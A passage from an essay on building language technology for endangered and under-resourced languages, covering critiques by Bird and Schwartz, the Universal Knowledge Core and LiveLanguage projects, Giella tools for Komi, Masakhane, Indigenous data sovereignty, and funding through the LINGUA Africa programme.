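Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, replies that nobody systematically tests whether such technology improves a language's chances of survival. He also finds little evidence that 25 years of recording endangered languages has done much to save them. Bird had built recording apps and digital archives, but changed his mind while living in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia.

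Bird argues that languages decline largely because of social injustice, which software doesn't address. He borrows a list of five things a language needs to stay in use: functions, ways to learn it, people who want to learn it, favourable policies, and uses that differ from those of the dominant language. A translation or search tool may not meet the last condition if it only repeats what people already do in the larger language. Bird also cites an Australian survey in which most people cared less about proficiency than about identity and their connection to their culture, which a lemmatiser does not obviously help with. He suggests giving communities access to old recordings on their phones, or helping learners make their own spoken materials.

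This argument is strongest for small, mainly oral languages and much weaker against, say, a Hausa search engine, since tens of millions of people use Hausa every day. Bella and colleagues note that communities of that size are rarely powerless minorities.

Another complaint is that engineers who can't read a language, whatever its size, overlook errors in it. They may train on text in the wrong language, such as Twi pages labelled as Hawaiian. They may run a standard cleaning script that strips accents, even from a language such as Yorùbá, where accents distinguish words. They may also trust a score that doesn't measure what they think it does. BLEU, the standard score for translations, doesn't measure similarity of meaning, and an alternative, METEOR, recognises synonyms only in English.

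*Primum Non Nocere* (Schwartz, 2022) proposes four obligations for researchers who use Indigenous language data: to learn the history of colonisation, to deliver something the community has asked for, to answer to its governing bodies, and to do no harm. In practice, researchers would build a relationship with the community before the project begins, then report to its institutions much as they report to a funding agency.

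Schwartz also counted the languages named in 9,602 abstracts from the field's main conferences and journals between 2013 and 2021. About 83% named no language, and Schwartz assumes that nearly all of those papers were about English. Eleven abstracts mentioned an Indigenous language of North America, and none mentioned one of South America. Some papers presumably name other languages only in the main text, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it. Bella and colleagues cite the 83% as the share of papers about English at a single conference, but Schwartz's figure is the share of abstracts that named no language, across several conferences and journals.

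The weak point of Schwartz's proposal is that it needs an institution with authority to speak for a language. Many Indigenous nations have one, but no single body can speak for 80 million Swahili speakers in several countries. Bird admits that small communities are divided too. Outsiders can unknowingly ally themselves with one clan or gatekeeper, and a project may be shut down after years of work.

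### The Universal Knowledge Core and LiveLanguage

Bella and colleagues have tried to put local control into practice with their dictionary database, the Universal Knowledge Core. It has one layer of concepts that languages share and a separate lexicon for each language. It can record that Swahili *mchele* (uncooked rice) is narrower than "rice" and that Swahili has no general word for rice. A concept specific to one language can stay in that language's lexicon. The format scores zero for bias on the test of 32 difficult concepts, as its designers intended. However, the shared concepts originally came from an English database, so the content still leans towards English.

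In early 2024 the database held about 1.9 million words from over 2,100 languages, an average of roughly 900 per language. Only 7% of the lexicons, or about 150, had more than 1,000 words, while those of the major European languages had over 50,000. The database also recorded 39,000 lexical gaps in 744 languages. More than 38,000 of these concerned kinship, so it had very little information on gaps in areas such as food or colour. Many of the kinship gaps came from Murdock's survey, so even a project committed to local control got much of its coverage from a mass technique.

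The LiveLanguage initiative is meant to fill in the rest, in six steps:

1. A local institution decides what the project is for, which languages and topics it will cover, who will do the work and which tools they need.
2. LiveLanguage supplies software, loaded with any words the database already has.
3. Local people write and check the entries.
4. The institution publishes the results or uses them in its own applications.
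5. If it wishes, it shares them with LiveLanguage.
6. LiveLanguage links them to other languages and distributes them worldwide.

The local institution owns the results and sets the terms for their use. Its goals also determine the content. Bella and colleagues imagine a project to teach children minority languages of the Italian Alps, such as Mòcheno and Ladin. Teachers and students would start from a German or Italian lexicon and add everyday words. A project to preserve local culture might instead cover only food.

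The completed projects cover Scottish Gaelic, Mongolian and languages of India. Work on Arabic, Setswana and three languages of Indonesia was under way in 2024. Most of these languages have support from universities or governments, so the method remains largely untested for languages without such support. LiveLanguage depended on the University of Trento to maintain its database and tools, though the team planned to set up a foundation to do this.

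### Giella and the Komi texts

Giella, an open-source collection of dictionaries and transducers, follows neither approach exactly. Linguists who know the languages well write the rules and entries, and anybody can use them. Alnajjar took his tools for four endangered languages from Giella, and Jack Rueter made most of those tools.

This has produced working tools, including the dictionaries that helped a language model translate Komi and Erzya, but it also leaves four languages heavily dependent on one person. If Rueter stopped, somebody else would need both the grammatical knowledge and the technical skill to correct the rules. Alnajjar and Rueter helped build Ve'rdd, an online dictionary editor intended partly to get more people involved. It makes dictionary work easier to share, but transducers still require a specialist.

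A language can have useful text that nobody has turned into vectors, as Komi did. FU-Lab, a Komi language centre in Russia, had many Komi resources that, Alnajjar wrote in 2021, were "just waiting for lemmatization". The Komi transducer needed for this already existed. Vectors trained on the lemmatised text would have reflected how Komi writers use their words, rather than how Russian journalists use the translations. Training fastText on the unlemmatised text would have been an even easier first attempt.

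Two years later, Alnajjar and his colleagues were still copying Komi vectors from Finnish, so the larger collections had apparently not become available to them in usable form. The obstacle may have been organisational, since Alnajjar wrote that the work would need several parties to cooperate and share their data. He did not expect FU-Lab to refuse, but thought some other institutions might be too protective of their rights.

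### Masakhane, and whether participation improves quality

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, began with machine translation. Its projects bring together speakers, data collectors, engineers and evaluation specialists. Outsiders who fill roles that local people can't are expected to pass on their skills. Adelani worked with the network to mark names in text, and to translate news, in 21 African languages. Language coordinators supervised the work. Because annotation is expensive, the team aimed for about 2,000 sentences per language for names and 2,000 to 5,000 for translation.

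Supporters of speaker participation say it produces better tools, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A fair test would give two teams the same budget for the same language and let speakers direct only one team.

The closest evidence is about checking the data. Work on Yorùbá word vectors showed that text native speakers consider clean can give much better results, which is a good reason to have people on the team who can read the language. But the researchers chose the task and the method, so this doesn't show that the community must also choose the goals. Bella and colleagues argue that local control makes a project more useful and keeps people motivated. This is plausible, but they don't compare locally controlled projects with those run from outside.

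Bird would ask how much of the money went to Indigenous participants, whether the community received the product and can maintain it, and how participants judge the project. He would put these questions ahead of accuracy, so a highly accurate lemmatiser that no speaker uses would do badly by his criteria.

### Who owns the data?

A community's claim to ownership doesn't depend on whether participation improves accuracy. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024), in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, define the term as the right of Indigenous peoples to "govern the collection, ownership, and application" of data about them and their lands. Schwartz appeals to the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, which gives communities control of the intellectual property in their cultural heritage. Copyright, by contrast, normally belongs to whoever wrote a text or made a recording, or to a publisher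 or archive that has acquired the rights, and the community as a whole usually has no say.

In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian who develops technology for the Māori language, accuses American companies of taking data from communities, packaging it and selling it back to them. He adds that copyright can prevent people from returning material to the communities it came from.

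Alnajjar wants institutions to open their collections, while Mahelona wants communities to be able to refuse. These aims are compatible when an archive is withholding texts from the language's speakers, but they conflict when somebody has to choose a licence. An open licence normally lets anyone use the data without asking or paying, including a company that will sell the resulting tool. A community could require permission for commercial use, but then some developers, especially small ones without lawyers, would avoid the data, and their tools might not support the language.

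### Who pays?

Funders can settle the choice of licence before a project starts. LINGUA Africa, a 2026 programme, is a partnership between the Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* gives priority to projects with strong community engagement, but expects all of them to contribute openly licensed resources. A community that wanted to restrict commercial use would therefore have trouble qualifying. Two of the four partners are also linked to companies whose speech services Mahelona criticises. The suggested maximum grants were:

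| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developing models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Putting technology to use, for example in health or farming | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* reports that only 26 of more than 800 applications succeeded, about 3%. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that 85% of the applications came from Africa, so many people on the continent want to do this work. One winner, HausaNLP, is building models that distinguish Hausa dialects. Another, a Tanzanian college, is collecting the country's first substantial dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language.

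*LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers. That is a large share of Africa's people but at most a few per cent of its 2,000 languages. The Hub also aims for mass coverage. Its goal, according to iAfrica, is to provide one billion Africans with useful AI tools by 2029, which will be hard to reach without techniques that work for many languages at once.

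An earlier European programme also required open licences and offered up to $50,000 per project. Microsoft's *LINGUA* lists 11 winners, with very different levels of support. A national language centre runs the Maltese project, while a youth charity is collecting Romani data in Greece. The charity may find it much harder to keep the work going after the grant ends.

In many languages, $50,000 could probably pay for a small lemma corpus like the Bengali one, which took about two person-months. But dictionaries and transducers need corrections for decades. Bird recommends starting with a small pilot and applying for a series of grants, with Indigenous organisations eventually receiving the money directly.
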